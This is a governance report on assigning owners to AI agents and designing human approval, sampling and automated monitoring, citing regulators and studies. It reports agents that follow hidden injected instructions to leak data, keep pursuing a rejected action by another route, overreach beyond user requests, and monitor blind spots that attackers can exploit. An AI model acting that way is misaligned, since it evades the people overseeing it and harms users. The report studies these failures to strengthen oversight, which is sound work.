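IMDA starts with teams instead of a single owner, and illustrates how an organisation might divide the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, what data they may access and how problems get escalated. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cyber security teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

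Assigning a list of tasks covers more of the work than naming one person does, but an organisation could assign every task and still have nobody who must explain a particular agent's mistake. IMDA's identity rules don't fill this gap, because they let a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent or a department rather than a person. A company that follows them should also record the name of someone who must answer for the agent.

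In IMDA's case study, PwC Singapore adds the missing role of an accountable use case owner. The owner also confirms that the business needs the report-drafting system and that the system suits the purpose. A user chooses the report's sections, and the system's three agents retrieve source material and write a draft from standard templates.

Suppose a draft misstates a regulation. PwC's division of work gives an investigator somewhere to start:

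| What went wrong | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|
| A model update changed how the system summarises rules | AI Factory, the internal development group, which monitors model changes and manages updates |
| The system was connected to an unsuitable source | AI Factory, with advice from the technology risk team |
| The reviewer used the draft without checking it | The reviewer, since internal guidance treats every output as a first draft |
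| The system shouldn't have been drafting that kind of report | The use case owner |

Making AI Factory responsible for model updates is a good choice, because a user who sees only the finished draft can't tell that the model has changed. This is an easy case, though, because the system writes internal reports and a specialist reviews each draft before anyone relies on it. The published account includes no examples of mistakes, so it doesn't show whether this division of responsibility works when they happen.

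### Canada and Australia

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is closer to the New South Wales model. It tells departments to consider agents only where they have clearly defined and assigned accountability. Each agent needs a named role accountable for its outcomes and monitoring, a documented path for escalating problems, and a delegate to cover absences. The human owner remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its permissions, and is also accountable for any sub-agents.

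Naming a delegate is a small but valuable addition, because Marsh may be on a flight when the payer starts sending money to the wrong account. The delegate must also be able to use the switch. The register should give both the owner's name and role. The role stays correct when staff change, but if the post is vacant and only the role is listed, there is nobody to call.

Australia's federal government assigns accountability at two levels. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each agency has one or more accountable officials, who answer for how the agency carries out the government's AI policy. Each AI use case the policy covers has an accountable use case owner, who must register it, assess its impact, monitor it and reassess it when necessary. The agency's register must include the owner's name and email address.

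The use case owner may delegate these tasks. For most use cases the owner needs either the right skills or access to someone who has them, but the owner of a high-risk use case must personally be able to identify and manage risks. This stricter requirement is sensible because an owner who depends entirely on advisers may not recognise when to ask them.

Unlike the New South Wales guidance, these requirements are mandatory. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), whose current version took effect on 15 December 2025, applies to most federal departments and agencies. It covers only some uses of AI, including those that could cause more than insignificant harm if they failed, materially influence administrative decisions, or involve personal or classified information.

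The Australian Capital Territory Government's *DRAFT ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* is stricter. It requires each eligible project to have four senior "Responsible Officers", including the system owner, and recommends a different person for each role.

| Source | What gets an owner | People named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital NSW | Each agent | One, or up to three for mixed or linked agents | Optional |
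| IMDA | Teams share the work; PwC adds a use case owner | Depends on the organisation | Guidance |
| Government of Canada | Each agent and its sub-agents | One, plus a delegate | Guidance |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Each use case in scope | One, or several who split the role | Mandatory |
| ACT Government | Each eligible project | Four | Draft |

### One owner or several

The case for several owners is that few people understand both the work and the software. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies involve their technology staff and consider sharing accountability with them. It describes having a system owner for each of its own IT systems and an executive sponsor for each AI use case, who are together responsible for safe use and monitoring.

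The case for one owner is that people who share a duty may each leave it to the other. Suppose a sole owner would respond to 80% of alerts. Two owners who were just as attentive, and who acted independently, would miss only 4%, because both would have to miss the same alert (0.2 × 0.2). But if each responds to only half because the other is also watching, together they miss 25%, which is worse than one person. In general, if each of the two responds with probability p, then

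P(somebody responds) = 1 − (1 − p)²

This beats a sole owner's 80% only if p is above about 55%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a second owner helps only if the first stays alert.

A company can avoid most of this trade-off by dividing the duties. Marsh is accountable for the outcome, and the engineering lead is accountable to her for the software. Either may stop the agents without the other's consent, so a dangerous agent doesn't keep running while they disagree. Only Marsh may restart them, so the engineering lead can't restart a payment agent as soon as the software looks healthy.

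The territory's four officers may suit a system that helps decide who receives a public benefit, where specialists in different fields should each be able to object. They would be excessive for an agent that searches a staff manual. An organisation with four officers still has to decide who has the final say.

### Personal, shared and vendor-supplied agents

In an article for The Hacker News, a security vendor groups agents by who owns them. A personal agent works for one employee, usually with that employee's permissions. An organisational agent works for several people or teams, often with more access than any one of them has. A third-party agent comes as part of a vendor's product. The security vendor argues that shared agents are the riskiest because they frequently have no clear owner. It gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible, because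 people tend to notice when their own assistant misbehaves, whereas several teams can share an agent for a long time without asking who is responsible for it.

The employee is the natural owner of a personal agent, and Canada's rules for when an owner leaves also apply to these agents. But an employee shouldn't be able to create a transactional agent just by connecting an assistant to a company email account. A department can let staff own read-only assistants and require a manager to own any agent that changes shared data or makes commitments.

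A general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot is both personal and shared, because thousands of employees may use it, each for different work. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either treat the whole product as one complex use case and apply the controls for its riskiest use, or register each use separately with its own owner. One owner is simpler while staff use the assistant mainly for drafting and summaries. If the personnel department starts using it to compare job applicants, that use needs its own owner, because the IT manager who bought the licences cannot judge whether a comparison is fair.

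IMDA treats an organisation that deploys agents as accountable for what they do, whoever built them. The article in The Hacker News states that the vendor owns vendor-supplied agents, which is true of the software but misleading about accountability. If a hospital's agent has a fault, the vendor's engineers may fix it, but they can't explain why the hospital gave the agent access to patient records.

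The customer therefore needs its own accountable owner, who must be able to stop the agent by withdrawing its credentials or switching off the connection. That owner usually can't change how the agent works, so the contract has to provide some of the missing control. IMDA recommends settling who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and asking the vendor for narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, the customer can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

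### Who does what for the invoice agent

A responsibility table turns the owner's general duties into tasks for particular people. This one covers the invoice reader and payer. Under the limits in the register, the payer may pay up to £5,000 at a time, and a clerk approves any payment over £1,000.

| Task | Who does it | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the agents are for | Helen Marsh | Finance director |
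| Lower a payment limit | Marsh | Nobody |
| Raise a limit, or raise the £1,000 threshold | Engineers change the setting | Marsh and the finance director |
| Update the software or the model | Engineers | Marsh, if behaviour or access could change |
| Issue a credential | Security analyst | Marsh |
| Withdraw a credential | Security analyst | Nobody |
| Approve a payment over £1,000 | Clerk | Nobody, but may hold any payment |
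| Read a sample of the logs | Marsh's deputy | Nobody |
| Stop the agents | Marsh, her deputy, the engineering lead or the security analyst | Nobody |
| Restart them | Engineers | Marsh |
| Investigate a wrong payment | Security analyst and an accountant from another team | Nobody |
| Explain a wrong payment to the board | Marsh | Nobody |

An action that reduces risk needs only one person, while most actions that increase it need two. Marsh doesn't lead the investigation because her own decisions may be part of the cause. The clerk is accountable for checking a payment properly but not for how many payments arrive each morning, because Marsh set the threshold that determines that number.

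The table should also be short enough for people to remember. When something goes wrong late on a Friday, the clerk needs to know only that he may hold a payment and whom to call.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Article 26 requires "deployers", meaning organisations that use a high-risk AI system under their own authority, to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

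The Act's criteria for people who oversee AI come close to three of the four selection questions. Competence and training concern whether the person understands the work, authority concerns whether they can act, and support should include enough time. The Act doesn't require the person to want the outcome. It also doesn't require a single owner, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. A company could assign oversight to three trained supervisors and still need one accountable owner above them.

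Under the same article, if a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. The organisation can't meet the duty to suspend use unless the overseer has the authority to suspend the system or can get somebody to do so promptly. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

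Many companies would struggle to prove they had met the requirement. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that teams often assume an organisation chart is enough proof. Better evidence would include the accountable person's training record, the date they last tested the stop switch, and the hours their manager has set aside for the role.

These duties don't apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

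| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for some existing systems, so an organisation should check whether its system qualifies.

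The legal categories don't match the three access tiers. A read-only agent that ranks job applicants could well be high-risk under the law, while a transactional agent that pays suppliers probably isn't, because paying suppliers isn't one of the areas the law lists. The register therefore needs a separate field for legal status.

The same amending law relaxed the Act's broader duty on all organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. These organisations must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). An owner of the invoice agent may benefit from this lighter requirement, but the overseer of a high-risk system will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

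### Senior managers in UK finance

The EU duty falls on the organisation, but UK financial regulators can also act against an individual. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named senior people at financial firms answer for defined areas of the business. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a regulatory breach.

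A breach alone is therefore not enough to find a senior manager at fault. If a bank's agent released payments it shouldn't have, the regulator would have to look at what the manager did. A manager who asked how the limits worked, paid for tests and acted on the first warning would be in a much better position than one who signed a form and never followed up.

FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* reports that regulators have decided against creating a special position for AI within the regime, and argues that the responsible senior manager remains accountable for decisions handed to an algorithm. In a large bank, the person who owns an agent day to day will often be several levels below that manager. The register should name both, so that the senior manager knows the agent exists.

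It is less clear how well the senior manager must understand the agent. HCR Law asks whether a general grasp of a tool and its features is enough, or whether the manager needs to know its more complex features. Ropes & Gray reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026. The committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what it expects from senior managers. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA has committed to examples of good and poor practice but not to new rules.

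The regime is also changing. The FCA introduced a first group of changes on 24 April 2026, mainly to reduce unnecessary burden. For example, a criminal record check is now valid for six months instead of three. A second phase, which depends on legislation, may change the senior management roles.

### The organisation's liability and the owner's

The risk an employee takes in agreeing to own an agent depends on who is asking them to account for it.

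| Who raises the matter | Who normally has to answer | What they have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier or customer who lost money | The organisation | Broken contracts, wrong statements or carelessness |
| An EU regulator, over a high-risk system | The organisation, as deployer | Whether it assigned competent oversight and met its other duties |
| A UK financial regulator | The firm, and possibly a senior manager | The breach, and whether the manager took reasonable steps |
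| The owner's employer | The owner | How they did the job |

Being named in the register doesn't by itself make Marsh liable, but she could be personally liable for her own wrongdoing, such as helping a friend submit false invoices. The details vary by country.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a policy on legal accountability. The policy can set out who makes decisions and who pays within the company, but it can't take away an outsider's legal rights. It should also tell owners whether the company will pay for legal advice if a regulator contacts them.

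### When nobody can find the cause

When agents make a mistake, their owners may also struggle to find the cause. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, several agents work together on a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong. One agent plans the work, another retrieves the data and a third acts on it, and their logs are in different places. The organisation can't easily establish which agent or design choice caused the error, or show a regulator that it followed the rules.

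The guidance gives several reasons for this difficulty. An agent may start extra tasks or sub-agents that its operators can't see. It may act differently when given the same prompt again, because the model's output varies or the agent's surroundings have changed, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce the mistake. Some tools work outside the monitoring system. Recording more can also hide the few lines that matter among long chains of repetitive text.

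Suppose the invoice payer sends £900 to the wrong supplier. The reader may have misread a name, somebody may have planted a false instruction in the attachment, or the payer may have chosen the wrong item from the queue. Marsh can answer for the payment at once by acknowledging it, stopping the agents and explaining who approved their limits. But she can't promise that it won't happen again until somebody finds the cause.

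An owner should therefore test the records before accepting an agent. Someone outside the project should pick a payment from the trial period and try to trace it from the invoice to the bank, using only the logs. If that takes two days, or the trail ends at the shared queue, the agents aren't ready. Digital NSW recommends keeping a timestamped record of inputs, actions and outputs that an agency can export if someone challenges a result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping one combined log of all exchanges between agents, and having agents give sources for the key parts of their answers.

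### The moral crumple zone

If an organisation can't find the cause of a failure, it may blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

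The argument is that designers, managers and software all shape what an automated system does, while the operator watches and steps in when something fails. By then the operator may have little time, poor information and few options. But people are used to looking for one person who was in charge, so they blame the operator, who is the easiest to see, and give less attention to the decisions that left the operator with so little control.

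Elish uses two accidents as examples. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-room light showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, and many early accounts emphasised human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, after years of automation doing most of the flying. They made serious mistakes, and all 228 people on board died.

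Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens, and neither involved an AI agent. But the same pattern could easily occur in an accounts department. If a clerk approves 200 payments in a morning and one is forged, the log will list him as the approver. It may not record who decided that one person could check that many payments, or who decided to leave the original order off the approval screen.

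One objection to naming owners at all is that a company might assign ten agents to a junior manager who can't alter any of them, and then blame her when something goes wrong. Her name in the register would make the company look well governed while protecting the executives who cut the testing budget.

A named owner speeds up correction. Suppose the account is losing £3,000 an hour to forged invoices. If staff notice but need six hours to find out who may stop the payer, the account loses another £18,000. If Marsh's number is on the alert and she stops the payer within ten minutes, the further loss is £500. A person who knows she will have to explain a payment limit is also more likely to question it before launch. Naming Marsh can also protect the clerk, because she helped design his job and will be questioned first.

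This reply is persuasive, but the New South Wales and Canadian guides give no figures on whether faults are corrected faster when an owner is named. Naming an owner might also delay correction. If Marsh expects to be punished for every error, she may spend the afternoon trying to fix the agent quietly before telling anyone.

Which argument holds depends on how the organisation sets up the role.

| | The owner can speed up correction | The owner is likely to take unfair blame |
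|---|---|---|
| Power | Can stop the agent and lower its limits | Has to ask another department |
| Design | Helped set the limits before launch | Inherited them after launch |
| Information | Gets alerts and can follow the logs | Learns of problems from complaints |
| Time | Has hours set aside for the agent | Took it on top of a full job |
| After a mistake | Investigators also examine the design, the budget and senior decisions | The inquiry ends at the owner or the clerk |

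An agent's proposed owner should be able to list what is missing and refuse the role until somebody provides it. If the head of IT won't give Marsh a stop switch, the finance director should remain the agent's owner until Marsh has one, because the finance director can get the agent stopped.

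## Making human approval and review work

An owner can't watch every action an agent takes, so the organisation has to decide which actions a person sees, and when. Someone can approve an action before it runs, be notified while it runs, or check a sample of actions afterwards. The organisation can also forbid an action.

### Choosing how to treat each action

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three classes by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible. Notify actions are medium-risk and proceed with an operator's knowledge. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person's approval. AWS says the gateway should enforce these classes before the agent can act.

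AWS has no class for forbidden actions, but it filters out requests that break policy before reviewers see them. An explicit class is safer because nobody can then approve such an action by mistake. Claude Code has one, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic designed its automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

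The table maps the four choices to the three tiers. The first three columns of actions match AWS's autonomous, notify and approve classes.

| Tier | Run, and sample afterwards | Run, and notify someone | Wait for approval | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Searches within named sources | An unusually large read | A web request that could carry private data out | Sources the task doesn't need |
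| Read-write | Edits that someone can restore | Large batches of such edits | Deletions from the live system | Changes to logs, backups or the agent's own permissions |
| Transactional | Small refunds to the original card | Matched payments that someone can still cancel | Payments above a threshold | Editing bank details, accepting contracts |

A notice or a cancellation window is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Otherwise the company has in effect chosen to review the action afterwards. But people who pay attention can supervise well this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps than new ones but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

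IMDA also gives unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, as a reason to ask for approval. An invoice agent might therefore ask for approval of a £900 bill from a supplier that usually charges £90, even if the approval threshold is higher.

An organisation also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a shell command can last for the whole project. This seems the wrong way round, since a shell command can do far more damage than a file edit. CodeBuddy partly makes up for it by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved that kind of command before.

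### What an approver has to see

An approver can check every detail on the screen and still approve something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

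Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
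| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's instruction word for word, the exact action, and a single statement of what that action and the earlier steps would do together, linked to the evidence. In the example, it showed the approver that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor.

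Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment the difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The gap between the first screen and the last is much larger. IMDA advises against giving approvers long logs, but this study suggests that a log is still much better than a one-line request. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they were also expecting trouble more than a clerk would.

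AWS would include the agent's reasoning in each approval request, along with the action, its likely impact and the history. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may still give a plausible explanation, so the facts on the screen should come from the gateway's records, and the screen should label the explanation as the agent's.

### What an approver has to be able to do

An approver needs options besides accepting or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check in AWS's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", the person can change its details or add information before it runs. For example, a clerk who sees that only the VAT on an invoice is wrong should be able to correct it, or hold the payment while she phones the supplier.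 IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for approving or rejecting a high-risk action.

A rejection also has to stay in force. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The gateway should therefore refuse other routes to the same result until a person changes the decision. It should also check that the action it runs is exactly the one the person approved, and ask again if the amount or payee has changed.

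Finally, the approver may be unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the software takes a safe default action. IMDA's default is to refuse the request. Refusing is right for payments, since a late payment usually costs less than a wrong one, but an agent that shuts down an overheating machine shouldn't wait for an absent approver.

### Approving an action and owning the agent

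At the invoice company, the clerk decides on individual payments and Helen Marsh, the agent's owner, sets the limits. Not every agent needs different people for these two jobs.

Different people should hold the roles when an action moves money, makes a commitment or affects someone outside the team. Marsh benefits from a fast payment run. If she also approved the payments, nobody would be well placed to notice that her limits were too loose. The clerk must also be able to reject payments without missing a target Marsh set for him.

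One person can reasonably do both jobs for an assistant that edits only that person's own files, where mistakes are easy to undo and hurt nobody else. A second approver would mostly add delay.

Keeping the roles apart can leave an owner who never sees the requests unaware that the screen is useless. Marsh could sit with the clerk for half an hour each month and try to judge the payments herself, without releasing any.

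### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when there are signs that it's wrong. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. A reviewer can show automation bias without approval fatigue, for example by trusting the first request of the day too readily.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. They may have more opinions about plans, but they probably also read a plan more carefully than the fortieth command of the day.

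Anthropic then ran a more direct test. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when the tester had answered 50 or more requests.

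This is strong evidence that people click through approval requests, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. And Anthropic sells the automated reviewer it compared with the testers.

People without software jobs did better in Yan's preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they reviewed (40.3%). They averaged 142 seconds for the whole day, or about 8 seconds per action.

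Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly nine in ten people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only about one in five let it post publicly that the user was away.

Another group in Yan's study could write rules in advance, marking actions as "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the software asked them about. User-set rules are therefore not enough on their own, and an organisation has to make some of the "never" decisions for its users.

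When requests become tiresome, people also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

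### Reviewing 400 requests a day

Suppose an agent sends 400 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. That is 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. If R is the number of requests, m the minutes for each and h the hours a reviewer can spend on them, then

reviewers needed = R × m ÷ (60 × h)

If each reviewer has six usable hours a day, the company needs 400 requests × 2 minutes ÷ 360 minutes, or about 2.2 reviewers. In practice that means three, before allowing for holidays or for surges such as 150 requests arriving on Monday morning. A single clerk with three hours a day for the work can review 90 requests, so the other 310 must be handled another way.

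The better remedy is to send the clerk fewer requests, because asking him to go faster wouldn't solve the problem. At the 8 seconds per request that Yan's participants took, he could answer all 400 in under an hour, but he wouldn't have looked up any purchase orders. To reduce the number of requests, ordinary software can reject invoices with no matching order, the company can forbid some kinds of payment, and small reversible payments can go through without approval, with a sample checked later.

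Sending reviewers fewer requests can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the second can lead to a worse outcome because each request uses up the reviewer's attention. As an invented example, suppose there are ten dangerous actions a day. If the first guard includes four of them in its five requests and a fresh reviewer stops all four, six get through. If the second guard includes all ten in its 500 requests and a tired reviewer stops one, nine get through. The paper's own results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers.

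An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending hundreds of odd but harmless invoices before the forged one. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, mainly to spot backlogs. A sudden rise is also a reason to slow the agent down.

### Checking a sample of 50

A sample check costs less but, like the preview of 20 phone numbers, it can easily miss a rare error. If an error occurs in a fraction p of actions, a random sample of n actions has this chance of containing at least one:

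P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of an agent's actions are errors, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one. The reviewer would find nothing wrong about six times out of ten. Fifty clean results are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

| Sample | Chance of including a 1% error | Chance of including a 0.1% error | Review time at two minutes each |
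|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 100 hours |

The reviewer also has to recognise errors. A reviewer who notices only half of them has about a 22% chance of finding any in a sample of 50.

Reviewing 50 actions a day gives a sample of 300 in six days, which is enough to notice a fault that affects 1% of actions. But a reviewer who checks 50 of 400 payments each day will see only about one in eight of the wrong ones, and the rest will go through. Sampling therefore suits actions that the company can undo once it learns of a fault.

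Reviewers will want to check suspicious cases, and they should also check all the largest payments. But they need to keep a random sample separate from these cases, because only that sample can be used to estimate how often the agent is wrong.

### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking the share of actions that human approvers reject or change (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

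Neither figure is easy to interpret alone. Here are two agents with the same override rate, assuming that the reviewers never reject a good request:

| | Errors in 400 requests | Share the reviewer catches | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive reviewer | 4 | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 40 | 10% | 1% | 36 |

Response times are also hard to interpret on their own. Eight seconds may be plenty for reviewing a monthly electricity bill but far too short for a contract. It's more informative to check whether a reviewer spends longer on difficult requests than on easy ones.

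IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. If one clerk rejects 6% of payments and the rest reject 1%, that clerk may be too cautious, or the others may be approving payments without reading them.

Planted errors can distinguish these cases. At the invoice company, a security analyst could add two false payments to the 400 requests the clerk reviews each day. Some would be duplicates, some would have a changed account number, and a few would look harmless unless the clerk checked an earlier step. The gateway would mark them as tests without showing the clerk, and would not send them to the bank even if he approved them.

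After 20 working days there would be 40 results. If the clerk caught 30, his catch rate would be 75%, with a plausible range from roughly 60% to 86%. The company can then estimate the errors it hasn't seen:

real errors = real errors caught ÷ catch rate

If the clerk stops three real errors a day and catches 75% of the planted ones, there were probably about four real errors, and one got through. If he catches only 25%, there were probably twelve, and nine got through. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the analyst should base them on past mistakes. She should also count how many good payments the clerk rejects, since he could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

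The clerks should know that they will be tested, but not when. If the catch rate falls after lunch or after the fiftieth request, Marsh should shorten the sessions or improve the screen before blaming anyone. Punishing individual clerks for their results would encourage them to reject anything unfamiliar.

### Supervising 30,000 agents

Having people check every decision becomes impractical at the scale Anthropic reported in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking them at two minutes each would take over 33 million hours, or about 265,000 people reviewing for six hours a day.

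Anthropic uses software instead. A monitor checks every action before it runs and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looks at the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which would mean that people read about one transcript in every one to two million.

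Anthropic would need between 6,000 and 10,000 owners under the New South Wales limit on agents per owner. But many agents on such a platform probably share the same tools and permissions, so a named person could own that set-up instead of each running copy. She could answer for what the set-up allows, what the monitor blocks and who can stop it, though she couldn't claim to know what each copy did at a given time.

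One person can follow only a few agents closely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When Claude Code reviews other people's code for him, he goes back to looking at each review himself.

The owner of a large set-up can still use people's time well. One block in 47,000 comes to about 690 a day, which four people could check for false alarms at two minutes each. Finding out what the software misses is harder. If people read a random 300 flagged transcripts each week that would otherwise never reach a person, and find nothing serious, the rest could still include nearly a thousand serious cases. Planted errors are therefore even more useful here than with human reviewers, because the owner can run thousands overnight.

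### For and against automated reviewers

The main argument for an automated reviewer is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did no worse as sessions got longer. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so having an ordinary user review what it let through would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

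An automated reviewer can also check an agent's actions without reading its justifications. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. This makes it hard for the agent, or for text planted in a document, to influence the classifier's decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person.

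The first objection to the classifier is that it makes errors on real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its own staff's agents had gone too far, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is a serious weakness because an approval is meant to establish whether somebody has consented. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would have one or two wrongly blocked daily.

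Some of the other evidence for automated review is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reports that, in a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in automatic mode. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with automatic review. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

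Referring only the risky actions to people doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and correctly passed all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

An agent and its reviewer can also share a blind spot, as two payment agents built on the same model can. A classifier used as a reviewer may miss the same error every time, whereas a tired clerk misses errors more or less at random. An attacker who finds that error can use it on every agent the classifier reviews.

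For reversible work in large volumes, an automated reviewer is probably better than a person who clicks "approve" all day. The reviewer should be able to block actions or refer them to a person, but not grant an agent more access. It also needs a named owner who tests it. Irreversible, high-value actions still need a person with enough time to check them. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

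## Keeping tiers and owners up to date

A register entry can go out of date the day after someone checks the agent, because an engineer has added a tool or the owner has changed jobs. An organisation therefore has to decide which changes require a new classification, who takes over when an owner leaves, and how to shut an agent down.

### Changes that require a new classification

| Change | Why it matters | What to check |
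|---|---|---|
| New tool | It adds actions | The most consequential action the tool permits |
| New credential or group membership | It may permit more than any current tool uses | The permission list in the system that issued it |
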